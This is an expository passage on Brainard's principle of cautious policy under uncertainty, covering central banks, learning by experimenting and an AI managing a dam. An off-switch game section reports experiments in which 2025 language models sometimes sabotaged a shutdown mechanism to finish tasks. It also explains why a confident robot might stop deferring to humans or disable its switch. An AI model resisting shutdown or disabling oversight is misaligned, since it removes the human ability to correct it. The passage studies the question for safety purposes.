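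The proof compares two situations. Each unit of the instrument moves the outcome 0.1 closer to its target in the first and 0.1 further away in the second. The estimates are biased by −0.1 in the first and +0.1 in the second, so they average zero in both. The bank would see the same kind of data either way, so it can't tell which situation it is in. If it sets its instrument to a, the losses are (1 − 0.1a)² and (1 + 0.1a)², which average 1 + 0.01a². Unless the bank always does nothing, its average loss must exceed 1 in at least one of the two situations. The same holds for regret, since a bank that knew the true effect could hit the target in either situation.

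If the possible bias is tiny, the damage may be tiny too. A very small change in what the bank considers possible changes which action has the best guarantee, as with the jump to zero in Barlevy's version of Brainard's model. The more useful result, for a bank that follows the damped rule with one instrument and several targets, is that the worst-case loss rises at least in proportion to the possible bias.

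Noise has no such effect on the worst case. If every estimate becomes twice as noisy, the most damaging true effects also become twice as large, and the largest average loss stays the same. Montiel Olea and colleagues therefore recommend estimates with little bias, even if they are noisy. Economists often estimate the effects of interest rates with a vector autoregression, a small system of equations run forward to predict later effects. These estimates are fairly precise but can be biased if the system leaves something out. Local projections, which estimate the effect at each future date separately, are noisier but less biased. Noise still matters for any particular true effect, so this advice is for a bank that worries about the worst case.

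A small possible bias has nearly the opposite implication for some yes-or-no decisions. *Statistical Decisions and Partial Identification* (2026) considers whether to give a treatment to one population when the evidence comes from another, such as a group of volunteers. If the two populations can differ only slightly, a decision-maker who wants to minimize the largest regret should ignore the possible difference and follow the estimate.

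The two results differ because they involve different losses when an effect is very small. Giving a treatment that does almost no good or harm is a minor mistake. But a central bank that knew the direction of a very small effect could use its instrument enough to hit the target, so it loses the whole gain by not knowing the direction. If the instrument were limited, the bank could no longer hit the target when the effect was very weak, and a small bias would not be enough for the regret argument.

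For yes-or-no decisions, Opocher describes a 2012 result by Jörg Stoye in which the decision-maker should randomize when the possible bias is larger and ignore the data when it is severe. Randomizing is a kind of damping for decisions with no half-sized option. However, the regret criterion may not settle which rule to use. *Epsilon-Minimax Solutions of Statistical Decision Problems* (2025) notes that infinitely many rules tie for the lowest worst-case regret when the possible bias is at least about 1.25 times the standard error.

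### Averaging over plausible effects

Two weeks before Montiel Olea and colleagues did, Kitagawa and Martinalli (2026) argued against the plug-in rule in *Evidence-Based Policy Choice in Macroeconomics*. Their main alternative is a Bayesian rule, which minimizes the average loss over the effects that remain plausible given the data. They do not derive bounds on its worst-case performance.

They applied both rules to a decision at the start of 2006, when the American federal funds rate was about 4%. The central bank had to choose the rate for the next eight quarters, aiming for inflation of 2% and output at its sustainable level. Under the plug-in rule, the rate would have risen to 15.2% in the second quarter, fallen, and then climbed to 16.2% in the seventh. The Bayesian path was smoother, though still well above the actual rate. Its expected loss was 55.3, compared with 66.2 for the plug-in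 path and 67.9 for the path the Federal Reserve actually followed. The Bayesian path necessarily has the lowest expected loss because they chose it to minimize that loss, but the plug-in path's drastic moves would have improved very little on the actual path.

Those paths also require the bank to surprise the public every quarter, which people would eventually notice. When the bank instead announced its plans in advance, the plug-in rule gave lower rates than the Federal Reserve actually set from the fourth quarter on. The plug-in rule's expected loss was 179.5, compared with 150.2 for the actual path and 68.6 for the Bayesian one.

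Kitagawa and Martinalli then simulated the rules at 5,000 plausible sets of true effects. When the bank acted by surprise, the Bayesian rule had the lower average loss in more than 99.9% of them, and the plug-in rule's median regret was about eight times as large. The Bayesian rule's share fell to 95.1% when the bank announced its plans, and the plug-in rule's median regret was about three times as large. The test favours the Bayesian rule, since the true effects came from much the same range the rule treats as plausible. It provides little evidence about the unlikely combinations of effects that determine a worst-case guarantee.

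Pulling the plug-in path towards a reference path that kept the interest rate at its current level usually helped, but far less than the Bayesian rule did. When the bank acted by surprise, the plug-in rule's median regret was only about 1.3 times that of the best rule that did this. Moving the whole path closer to the status quo is a poor substitute for the Bayesian rule, which cuts back most on the parts of the path whose effects are most uncertain.

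In another version of the problem, the data and a few assumptions about the direction of the effects were not enough to determine all of the effects. Kitagawa and Martinalli averaged over what they could learn from the data and planned for the worst case over the rest. When they minimized the largest loss, the worst case was at the edge of the allowed range for 98% of their draws from the plausible values, a problem Svensson had also raised about robust control. At that edge, future shocks did so much damage that every policy looked bad. When they minimized the largest regret, the worst case was inside the range for 75% of the draws, because regret leaves out losses that no policy could have prevented.

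## How repeated decisions change the advice

A central bank that takes four steps this quarter instead of five can take more next quarter, after seeing how inflation responded to the first four. But firms and households can also anticipate what the bank will do next, which can make its caution counterproductive.

### A small first step or a small total

Suppose inflation is again 10 tenths of a point above target, and any excess the bank doesn't remove this quarter carries over into the next. Raising the interest rate by one step for one quarter permanently lowers inflation by an average of 2 tenths. The error in this estimate is different every quarter, so the bank cannot learn from past results.

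Under these assumptions, the bank should apply the one-period formula each quarter to whatever gap remains. The average gap then shrinks by 80% a quarter if the t-statistic is 2, and by 50% if it is 1.

| Quarter | Average gap (t = 2) | Average steps (t = 2) | Average gap (t = 1) | Average steps (t = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 4 | 10 | 2.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.8 | 5 | 1.25 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 2.5 | 0.63 |
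| 4 | 0.08 | 0.03 | 1.25 | 0.31 |
| All quarters | | 5 | | 5 |

In both cases the steps eventually add up to five, the same as the single step a bank certain of its instrument's effect would take in the first quarter, so uncertainty delays part of the response without reducing the total. With a t-statistic of 2, the expected squared misses over all quarters add up to 25, compared with 33.3 if the bank took the certainty-equivalent action every quarter.

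The total does shrink if outside pressure pushes inflation 10 tenths above target again each quarter and a higher interest rate lowers inflation only while it is in place. The bank then faces Brainard's original problem each time. It holds the rate four steps up, and inflation averages 2 tenths above target for as long as the pressure continues.

The bank may also trust its estimate at the current interest rate and doubt only the effect of changing the rate. If it looks one quarter ahead, it raises the rate by a total of 4 steps after the first decision, 4.8 after the second and 4.96 after the third, each time closing 80% of the remaining distance to 5. Economists call this partial adjustment. *Partial Adjustment As Optimal Response in a Dynamic Brainard Model* derives it as the best response to shocks in the simplest version of a dynamic Brainard model.

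Wieland (1998), in *Monetary Policy and Uncertainty about the Natural Unemployment Rate*, calculated how a central bank would reverse a rise in inflation when it is unsure how strongly unemployment affects inflation and what the natural rate is (the level of unemployment at which inflation stays steady). A bank that ignored both uncertainties would raise the real interest rate by 4 percentage points and expect inflation to return to target within a year. A cautious bank would start with a rise of 2.1 points and expect to need about four years.

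Doubt about the effect of unemployment accounts for 1.6 points of the 1.9-point difference. The other 0.3 points arise because a cautious bank moves back towards conditions it knows, as in Sack's estimates for the Federal Reserve. Here that means the past average unemployment rate, which was below the natural rate.

### Acting in order to learn

If the effect of an interest-rate step stays the same from quarter to quarter, the bank can learn it from the results, and a larger action makes it easier to learn. Suppose again that each step lowers inflation by either 1 tenth or 3 tenths. After one step, inflation should be 9 or 7 tenths above target, a difference that other influences could easily hide. After four steps, it should be either 6 tenths above target or 2 tenths below.

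Suppose the other influences are equally likely to move inflation by any amount from 10 tenths down to 10 tenths up. If the bank takes r steps, the possible results span 20 tenths under either effect, but the range under the weak effect is 2r tenths higher than the range under the strong effect. A result where the two ranges overlap is equally likely under either effect, so the bank learns nothing from it. There is an r/10 chance that the result falls outside the overlap and shows the bank which effect is the true one.

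Now give the bank one more decision, against a later disturbance of X tenths. If it has learned the effect, it can offset that disturbance exactly. If it hasn't, the best it can do leaves an expected loss of 0.2X², by the one-period formula. Leaving out the noise it cannot control, its expected loss over both decisions is

(10 − 2r)² + r² + (1 − r/10) × 0.2X²

and the best first action is r = 4 + X²/500.

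| Later disturbance | Best first action | Expected loss, best first action | Expected loss, 4 steps | Expected loss, 5 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 20 | 20 | 25 |
| 10 | 4.2 | 31.8 | 32 | 35 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 64.8 | 68 | 65 |
| 30 | 5.8 | 111.8 | 128 | 115 |

When the later disturbance is as large as the first, the best action is slightly above Brainard's four steps, and the bank gains less than 1% from it. When the later disturbance is three times as large, the gain is about 13%, and the bank should take more than the certainty-equivalent five steps, deliberately overshooting to learn.

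Prescott (1972), in *The Multi-Period Control Problem Under Uncertainty*, studied this trade-off over many periods for a policymaker who is uncertain about a single effect. He concluded that experimentation becomes important when the uncertainty is large. The cautious policy and the best policy differed little unless the uncertainty was so large that the estimated effect was statistically insignificant.

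In Wieland's 1998 paper, the bank is uncertain about two quantities and cares only about inflation. He compared four levels of uncertainty, with t-statistics from about 2.5 down to 1.5. At every level, the best policy was more aggressive than the cautious one, but it was usually less aggressive than the certainty-equivalent policy. It was more aggressive than the certainty-equivalent policy only when uncertainty was highest and inflation was already close to target. A cautious bank does almost nothing when inflation is near target, so it learns very little, even though it knows that shocks will come later. When inflation is far from target, even a cautious bank has to change unemployment substantially, and it gets much of the information that way. Wieland also found that the bank experimented less when it cared less about the future.

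An agent that never experiments can get stuck. Wieland's *Learning by Doing and the Value of Optimal Experimentation* (1996, journal version 2000) gives an example in which an agent sets x and wants an outcome of zero. The agent knows that the outcome is either 4 − x or x − 1, plus noise, so the right setting is either 4 or 1. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the setting with the lowest expected loss today is 2.5. But at 2.5 both formulas give 1.5, so the outcome doesn't help the agent tell which formula is right, and it has no reason to change its beliefs or its setting.

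The compromise between the two views is the only setting here from which the agent can never learn which view is right. Trying a setting of 4 instead would raise the expected squared miss from 2.25 to 4.5 for one period, again leaving out the noise. If the result was clear enough to settle the question, the expected squared miss would then be 2.25 lower in every later period than under the compromise.

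Traps of this kind are more common when the agent is uncertain about every value of the relationship than when it is choosing between two. In one of Wieland's simulations, an agent that updated its beliefs but never experimented kept its setting near 1.4 for almost 40 periods, although the right setting was 4. An agent that experimented avoided this by accepting slightly worse results at first. *Monetary Policy, Parameter Uncertainty and Optimal Learning* (Wieland, 1999) applied the idea to Germany after reunification, when the central bank faced an economy it had no data on. A bank that kept learning separate from control could end up with persistently high money growth and inflation, as Germany did.

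Other economists found much smaller benefits. In *Benefits from U.S. Monetary Policy Experimentation* (2005), Cogley, Colacito and Sargent imagined an American central bank in the early 1960s that was unsure which of two models was true. In one, the bank could lower unemployment by accepting more inflation. In the other, only unexpected inflation lowered unemployment. Deliberate experiments improved the results by less than 1%, because random shocks to inflation already gave the bank the evidence it needed, whatever policy it chose.

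Many economists also dislike the idea of experimenting on the public. Blinder thought nobody should run policy experiments on a real economy just to improve an estimate, and Robert Lucas wrote that grand social experiments are "best admired at a distance". Cogley and colleagues suggest technical reasons for this reluctance: the true model may not be on the bank's list, the best experiment is very hard to compute, and many badly designed experiments are worse than none.

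Svensson and Williams (2008) found cases in which a central bank did worse by learning, partly because the public in their model learned the same things at the same time. According to *Endogenous Learning from Incremental Actions* (2019), a decision-maker who can add to an action but never take any of it back has a reason to do less, because waiting allows a better-informed choice, but also a reason to do more, because acting sooner brings information sooner.

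### Asking instead of experimenting

A machine that is unsure what people want can ask them, whereas a central bank can't ask the economy how strongly interest rates work. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) works out when the machine has a reason to ask. In the game, a robot must decide whether to take an action that may be good or bad for a human. Its goal is to do what is best for the human, but only the human knows what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

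Suppose the action is worth 10 to the human if it is good and −10 if it is bad, and switching off is worth 0. The robot thinks there is a 70% chance that the action is good. If it acts at once, the expected value is 7 − 3 = 4. If it waits for a human who always chooses correctly, the action happens only when it is good, so the expected value is 7. Waiting is worth less if the human sometimes chooses wrongly.

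| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Act at once | Ask a perfect human | Ask a human who is right 90% of the time | Ask a human who is right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 70% | 4 | 7 | 6 | 3 |
| 95% | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 5.5 |

With these equal stakes, the robot should ask whenever the human's reliability is higher than its own confidence. If p is the robot's confidence and q the human's reliability, acting is worth 10(2p − 1) and asking is worth 10(p + q − 1), so asking is better when q is greater than p. (This holds for a p of at least one half. Below that, the robot's alternative to asking is to switch itself off.)

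When the stakes are unequal, asking the human can be worthwhile even if the robot is more likely to be right. If the bad outcome is −100 instead of −10, a robot that is 95% confident gets an expected 4.5 by acting and about 8.1 by asking the human, who is right 90% of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by asking a perfectly rational human, and strictly gains if it thinks the action could be either good or bad. They also consider a human who makes mistakes mostly when little is at stake. If the robot's belief about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of asking is

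σ² × E[sensitivity] − |μ| × P(override)

The sensitivity is how much more likely the human is to allow the action when its value rises slightly. The override is a decision that goes against the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely the human's choices follow the action's value. With a perfectly rational human and a mean of 1, the advantage is about 0.08 when the standard deviation is 1 and about 0.40 when it is 2.

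If the human's choice of whether to press the off switch is unrelated to the action's value, the robot cannot gain by leaving the switch in place. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler has poor judgement, so the car should not offer the toddler an off switch.

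Making a robot more doubtful than its evidence warrants, so that it always asks, can make it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, such a robot proposed worse actions, and it lost more value when it had more actions to choose from.

The game described by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ends after one decision. Extending it to repeated decisions is an inference, but it uses the same arithmetic. Suppose a robot that is 70% confident in an action asks a human who is right 90% of the time, and the human approves. By Bayes' rule, the robot's confidence that the action is good rises to about 95%. When the same choice comes up again at equal stakes, its confidence exceeds the human's reliability, so it should act without asking. Each answer removes some of the doubt that made the robot ask. AI safety researchers call a general form of this difficulty the problem of fully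 updated deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that a robot with another source of information might disable the switch, learn from that source, and then decide for itself.

In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Wängberg and colleagues (2017) regard the assumed normal distribution and particular pattern of human mistakes as typically unrealistic. They solved the game for any beliefs and any pattern of irrationality, and found that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) object that the irrational human in their version tries to get the worst outcome, and that the robot never learns what the human prefers.

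In one version of the problem, the human first tells the robot which of several options she prefers, and the robot estimates her values from her answers. If she is fully rational, the robot always stays under her supervision. If her rationality is limited, it stays only if it tracks how uncertain its estimates are, which a system that keeps only a single best guess of her values does not do.

Benavoli and colleagues also consider a person who cannot compare two options but has to pick one. She may choose differently on different days, and the robot will interpret this as poor judgement. In the table above, that would move her from the 90% column towards the 60% column, and the robot would have less reason to ask her. A robot could therefore stop consulting people on the questions where their values are unsettled.

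Their remedy for resistance to shutdown is to give the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no benefit from finishing a task can outweigh it. They cite experiments in which several 2025 language models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes sabotaged a shutdown mechanism to complete a task. With absolute priority, a robot would not weigh shutdown against other goals, whereas in the original off-switch game a confident enough robot facing a fallible human has a reason to disable the switch.

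### When others foresee the caution

Dupraz, Guilloux-Nefussi and Penalver (2019) show in *A Pitfall of Cautiousness in Monetary Policy* that a central bank may be worse off if people know it will be cautious. They add one assumption to Brainard's model, that inflation also depends on the inflation people expected. A robot that asks doesn't have this problem, because it loses nothing if the human knows it will ask.

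Some firms set their prices in advance. If they expect other prices to rise faster, they raise their own faster too, so in the simplest version of the model each extra point of expected inflation adds a point to actual inflation. Suppose everyone can foresee a shock that will push inflation one percentage point above target unless the bank acts. The bank is as unsure of its instrument's effect as before, so it offsets 80% of whatever pressure on inflation it faces.

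If firms expect inflation to be on target, the bank takes four steps and leaves inflation 2 tenths too high. Firms that foresee this add the 2 tenths to their prices. The bank then faces a gap of 12 tenths and takes 4.8 steps, which leaves inflation 2.4 tenths too high, and firms can foresee that too.

| Inflation firms expect (tenths above target) | Steps the bank takes | Resulting average inflation |
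|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 2.4 |
| 2.4 | 4.96 | 2.48 |
| 2.5 | 5 | 2.5 |

The firms' expectations are correct only in the last row. There the bank takes five steps, as many as if it had ignored its uncertainty, and runs all the risk it wanted to avoid. Inflation still ends up 2.5 tenths too high on average. The expected loss is 31.25, compared with 25 for a bank that everyone knows will ignore its uncertainty.

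Dupraz and colleagues call this the cautiousness bias. It arises when the bank decides afresh each time and takes firms' expectations as given. If the bank could commit in advance to responding fully to foreseen shocks, it would set the same interest rate, but firms would correctly expect inflation to be on target.

The bias also requires that people foresee the shock. If it comes as a surprise, firms have already set their prices, and Brainard's four steps are still best. If firms foresee half of it, the bank takes 4.5 steps and inflation ends up 2.25 tenths too high.

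One solution is to appoint a central banker who worries less about uncertainty than society does. That banker responds too strongly to surprises but does less damage through expectations. Dupraz and colleagues show that this is an improvement unless every shock is a surprise. In the example, if half the shocks are fully foreseen and half are surprises, the best central banker would take about 4.5 steps against a surprise instead of four. If all shocks were foreseen, the best central banker would ignore the uncertainty entirely.

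The timing of the bank's response depends on how people form expectations. If news spreads slowly, the bank can respond weakly at first, but it has to do more as firms gradually notice that inflation is off target. This resembles the gradual path of a cautious bank, except that the later moves make up for damage caused by the early caution. If firms look far ahead, the bank has to act more strongly from the start.

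All of these versions assume that people understand the bank's habits and know how strongly interest rates affect the economy, even though the bank itself does not know how strong the effect is. Real firms probably know less, so the bias may be weaker in practice. Farmers who depend on a dam may also form expectations about how it is managed. Andrew Caplin and John Leahy described a related problem in 1996 that does not depend on price-setting. If a central bank cuts its interest rate cautiously in a recession, investors may expect further cuts and wait for them, so the first cut achieves little.

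### What central bankers have said

Powell's advice to start with a smaller dose comes from a speech, *Monetary Policy in a Changing Economy* (Powell 2018), in which he also said that Brainard's principle does not always hold. He named two situations in which doing too little is worse than doing too much. The first is when a central bank is trying to prevent a severe event, such as a financial crisis or a long period with interest rates stuck near zero. Promising to do "whatever it takes" will then probably work better than promising cautious steps. The second is when inflation expectations begin to drift. A weak first response, or even the expectation of one, could make the drift worse. Dupraz and colleagues made a similar argument a year later.

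Powell also described two periods that show when waiting does little harm. In the late 1990s, American unemployment was so low that many officials expected inflation to rise. Alan Greenspan, then chair of the Federal Reserve, repeatedly persuaded them to wait one more meeting, and inflation fell. In the 1960s and 1970s, officials relied too much on poor estimates of the natural unemployment rate and paid too little attention to rising expectations, and inflation eventually reached double digits. Powell's explanation is that by the 1990s people expected inflation to return to normal, so the Federal Reserve could act late without doing much harm.

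Mario Draghi, then president of the European Central Bank, gave the best-known recent version of the cautious view in March 2019, when he said that "in a dark room you move with tiny steps". Dupraz and colleagues quote the remark at the start of their paper as an example of the reasoning they criticize.

In 2025, Federal Reserve officials also appealed to caution, but because they expected to learn more by waiting. In March, according to investingLive, Powell said that the Federal Reserve was in no hurry and was well placed to wait for greater clarity about the effects of the Trump administration's policies. Reuters quoted Michael Barr, a member of the Federal Reserve's board, as saying in his October speech *The economic outlook and monetary policy* (Barr, 2025) that officials should be "cautious about adjusting policy so that we can gather further data". Brainard's argument for caution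 would hold even if no further information ever arrived.

BasisPoint Insight's May 2026 commentary *Hasn't Central Banking Moved Beyond Brainard?* finds Brainard's logic in recent remarks by Sanjay Malhotra, governor of the Reserve Bank of India. It argues against that logic because too much caution may become the larger risk.

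## Where doubt about values enters the model

Suppose the AI at the dam knows how much of its water will arrive and what the weather will be, and is unsure only how to weigh the farms against the birds. Nobody in moral philosophy or AI research seems to have applied Brainard's formula to this kind of doubt. The closest work is by economists who studied central banks unsure of their own loss functions. Applying Brainard's model to an AI's values is therefore an inference, although the arithmetic is the same and AI researchers have proved one of the main steps for their own purposes.

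An AI may not know what level of something is ideal, how much each unit of it is worth, whether it does good or harm, or which of two goals matters. These doubts enter the formula in different places, and most do not change how much the AI should do if it chooses the action that is best on average.

### An unknown ideal and an unknown worth

Suppose one moral view puts the ideal level of some good at 8 and another puts it at 12, and the AI gives them equal odds. If T is the ideal and r is what the AI supplies, the loss is (T − r)². Supplying 10 gives an average loss of 4, while supplying 9 or 11 gives 5. If the two views were further apart, at 5 and 15, the AI should still supply 10. The unknown ideal enters the model the same way the weather did in the first dam example, so the uncertainty is additive and calls for no attenuation.

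The farms and the birds are an example of this, provided the two weights always add up to one. The best delivery is then 70 megalitres or 50, depending on which of them deserves three times the other's weight. If the two possibilities are equally likely, the AI should deliver 60, so it should release 100, just as it would if it were sure that the farms and the birds deserved equal weight.

Now suppose the AI can restore marsh beside the river. Each hectare is worth 4 if the frogs that would live there matter morally and nothing if they don't, and the two are equally likely. The effort grows with the area, so the value of restoring r hectares is

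wr − r²/2

where w is the worth of a hectare. An AI that knew w would restore w hectares. One that doesn't know maximizes the average value, 2r − r²/2, and restores 2. It would also restore 2 if w were either −10 or 14, because only the mean of w appears in the average. (In terms of the marginal-benefit test, the benefit of another hectare is w − r, a straight line in w.)

AI researchers have proved a general version of this. The total reward an AI expects from a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards in the situations the policy leads to, so it makes no difference whether the AI averages its possible reward functions and then plans, or works out the total under each and averages those. *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses this fact in a short proof, and *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) extends a 2007 version by Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir to a wider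 class of problems. An AI that maximizes expected reward and will learn nothing more about the reward behaves as if its average reward function were certainly correct, so its doubt does not make it more careful.

The AI may even be unsure whether marsh is good. A hectare might be worth 3 on one view and −1 on another, which holds that the lives of most wild animals contain more suffering than pleasure. Suppose the AI can also drain existing marsh, which counts as restoring a negative number of hectares. If the two views are equally likely, a hectare is worth 1 on average, so the AI restores 1 hectare.

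Here the choice of criterion matters more. Any restoration does harm on the second view, and any draining does harm on the first, so an AI that plans for the worst case leaves the marsh as it is. Regret is the shortfall from the best possible value, w²/2, and restoring r hectares gives a regret of (w − r)²/2. The largest regret across the two views is smallest at 1 hectare, where it is 2 on either view. Maximizing expected value also gives 1 hectare, but only because the odds are equal. If the AI were 90% confident in the first view, maximizing expected value would mean restoring 2.6 hectares, while minimizing the largest regret would still mean restoring 1.

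### All or nothing

*When Goodharting is optimal* (Armstrong, 2019) describes a robot on a row of three squares that might be rewarded under either of two functions. One gives it a point for every turn it spends on the left square, and the other gives it a point for every turn on the right. The robot assigns a probability of 50.1% to the first and 49.9% to the second. Its best policy is to go left and stay there forever, which earns an average of 0.501 points a turn. Alternating between the two ends would waste turns on the middle square.

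The robot's doubt has the same form as the doubt about the frogs, because value is again linear in the unknown. But no term like r²/2 limits how far the robot goes, so a tiny advantage in probability is enough to send it to one end of its range, and a shift of 0.2 percentage points would send it to the other.

This looks like a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Armstrong argues that the robot's behaviour is nevertheless optimal, in a sense that holds under both reward functions. Someone might care only about the right square and not yet know which function the robot will find more probable. That person should prefer a robot that acts only on the likelier function to one that walks back and forth, because the right square has an even chance of being favoured and the robot wastes no turns. The person would object only after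 learning that the right square was not favoured. This limits the argument, since people whose values an AI already considers less likely are in that position.

Armstrong thinks the robot's choice seems wrong mainly because human values have diminishing returns. A universe with twice as much friendship and no fun would not be as good as one with both. He therefore changes the example so that each further turn on a square is worth slightly less than the one before. After a thousand turns on one square, the next is still worth about an eighth as much as the first. Even with this slow decline, a robot that gives both functions some probability and discounts the future at all will keep returning to both squares forever.

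In a simpler case, where the value of each goal rises with the logarithm of the time spent on it and moving carries no penalty, the robot should divide its time in proportion to its probabilities, 50.1% to the left and 49.9% to the right.

Such a robot isn't attenuating in Brainard's sense, although it looks more cautious. It would divide its time in the same way if it knew for certain that the left was worth 0.501 and the right 0.499. Diminishing returns make value nonlinear in the action, which changes the certainty-equivalent action itself, whereas Brainard's result requires value to be nonlinear in the unknown quantity.

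The robot's choice also depends on which compromises are available. Suppose another square gives 0.7 points a turn under the first function and 0.5 under the second. Its average is 0.60, so the robot should go there, although a robot that used only the likelier function would still choose the left square. But if a square gave 1.5 points under the first function and −0.1 under the second, its average would be 0.70, and the robot would choose it even though it loses points under the second function. Averaging produces moderation when a compromise scores fairly well under each of the possible values, and can produce the opposite when those values conflict.

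Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied to Armstrong that the argument assumes the robot can never find out which reward function is right. If it can, treating the most likely or the average reward as its goal is nearly always a mistake. *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022) considers an AI that has the same chance of learning its true reward function at every step. Until it learns, its best policy balances the average reward against its ability to pursue whichever reward function is correct. An AI that might soon learn whether frogs matter therefore has a reason to avoid paving the marsh, but this reason comes from the chance of learning more rather than from the variance in Brainard's model.

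### The case where damping returns

Suppose the AI has flooded some nests and owes the birds compensation worth 10. It can pay by restoring marsh, but moral views differ on how much a hectare should count. On one view each hectare counts for 1, and on the other for 3, because the second also gives credit for the frogs. The odds are equal. If m is the credit for a hectare, the loss is

(10 − mr)²

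The average credit is 2, so the certainty-equivalent action is 5 hectares, which leaves the AI 5 short on the first view and 5 over on the second. The numbers are the same as in the example of the central bank that took four steps instead of five, so the AI should restore 4 hectares. The moral doubt now multiplies the action inside the squared term, so a larger action increases the doubt's effect.

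This result requires that restoring too much be as bad as restoring too little, which it might be if the marsh takes land from farmers. If excess did no harm and land were free, the AI should restore 10 hectares, which settles the debt on either view, whereas an AI sure that each hectare counted for 2 would need only 5. A charge of 1 per hectare would lower the best area only to 9. The same doubt can therefore reduce the area restored by a fifth or double it, depending on whether excess counts as a failure. Economists assume that it does when they square the distance from the target. That would be a strange assumption for many moral aims, such as relieving pain.

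| What the AI doubts | Certainty-equivalent action | Best on average | Worst case | Least regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal level, 8 or 12 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Worth of a hectare, 0 or 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Worth of a hectare, −1 or 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Which square counts (share of time on the left) | 100% | 100% | 50% | 50% |
| Credit for a hectare towards a debt, 1 or 3 | 5 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

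The robot's row leaves out the time it takes to cross the middle square. Averaging leads the AI away from the certainty-equivalent action only in the last row. Under expected-value reasoning, an AI has a reason to attenuate only where the benefit of acting curves downwards in the value it doubts. Anyone who wants an AI to be cautious about marshes merely because their worth is unclear has to use another criterion or argue that the AI's model of what matters is too simple.

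### When a moral weight depends on a fact

Levin and Williams (2003), in *Parameter Uncertainty and the Central Bank's Objective Function*, start from Brainard's model and multiply the squared distance from the target by a weight for how much missing the target matters. The weight does not change the bank's best action if the bank knows it, or if it is unknown but unrelated to how strongly policy affects the economy. An unknown weight does change the best action if the two are related, as they can be when the same habits of households and firms determine both how policy works and how much instability hurts.

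Write q for the weight and κ for the true effect of one step. Minimizing the average of q(x − κr)² gives

r = x · E[qκ] / E[qκ²]

The bank faces a disturbance of 10, and its steps lower inflation by either 1 or 3 tenths. The result depends on how bad a miss is in each case.

| Cost of a miss if policy is weak | Cost of a miss if policy is strong | Best number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.6 |
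| 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 1 | 5 |
| 9 | 1 | 6.7 |

Brainard's bank does less because it could overshoot if policy turns out to be strong. This reason for caution weakens if misses matter less when policy is strong. When the weight on a miss is inversely proportional to policy's effect, as in the third row, the attenuation disappears and the bank takes the certainty-equivalent five steps.

Levin and Williams found a similar cancellation in a standard model of the economy. If firms keep their prices fixed for longer, a change in output has less effect on inflation, but inflation does more harm. So the central bank's doubt about how long prices stay fixed has no net effect on its best policy. Other doubts can greatly change the relative weights on inflation and output. The weight on inflation is about 100 times the weight on output in a version of the model where some prices happen to last far longer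 than average, but the two are roughly equal if all prices last equally long.

Kimura and Kurozumi (2003), in *Optimal Monetary Policy in a Micro-founded Model with Parameter Uncertainty*, found that doubt can also raise a weight. In their model, some firms work out the best price and others follow a rule of thumb. The harm from changes in inflation depends on λ, the share of firms that work it out, according to the formula

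weight = (1 − λ)/(0.66λ)

If λ is one half, the weight on steady inflation is about 1.5. If λ is equally likely to be one quarter or three quarters, the weight is about 4.5 or 0.5 respectively, which averages about 2.5. The bank should therefore care more about steady inflation when it is unsure of λ, even though its average estimate of λ hasn't changed. Because it then cares relatively less about keeping interest rates steady, it responds to shocks more strongly. Kimura and Kurozumi separated this effect from the effect of doubt about how inflation behaves, and both made policy more aggressive.

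This kind of doubt does not always make policy more cautious, nor does it always make policy more aggressive. Kurozumi (2010), in *Optimal Monetary Policy under Parameter Uncertainty in a Simple Microfounded Model*, derived conditions under which it makes policy more aggressive. Edge, Laubach and Williams (2007), in *Welfare-Maximizing Monetary Policy under Parameter Uncertainty*, found that a central bank facing it should respond more to inflation and less to the output gap.

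Applying this to an AI is an inference, but a small one, since moral weights often depend on facts. The AI at the dam might not know how much fish can feel. If they feel a lot, each megalitre helps them more, and a mistake in either direction also hurts them more. The weight and the effect then rise together, as in the first row of the table, and the AI should attenuate more than Brainard's formula suggests.

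*Accounting for Context* (2026) describes another way for facts to affect weights. It starts with an AI whose values are a mixture of ethical theories, weighted by how much credence people give them, and argues that the weights should depend on the circumstances. Theories that judge actions by their consequences require the AI to predict many outcomes, and they do badly when computing power is limited or the facts are unclear. On this view, an AI that becomes less sure of what its actions will do should also change the weight it gives each theory. Factual doubt could therefore alter its action even where the formula for a fixed reward implies that it shouldn't.

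### Weights without a common unit

All these calculations average the views of different moral theories, which requires a common unit. At the dam, the AI gave equal probability to the farms mattering three times as much as the birds and to the reverse. Its answer depended on the choice of unit, and it delivered 60 megalitres because the weights always added up to one.

Suppose instead that the farms' weight is always 1. The birds' weight is then either 1/3 or 3, which averages 5/3, and the best delivery is 55. If the birds' weight is always 1, the best delivery is 65. The AI has the same beliefs about the ratio in all three versions and always acts on its average weights, but it releases about 92, 100 or 108 megalitres depending on the version.

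The debt to the birds has the same weakness. The calculation assumed that being 5 short on the first view was as bad as being 5 over on the second. If the AI counted losses on the second view at a quarter of that rate, the formula with q would give 5.4 hectares instead of 4, so a change of unit alone would turn attenuation into an aggressive response. The variance of a moral quantity across theories therefore has no meaning until someone specifies how the theories' units compare.

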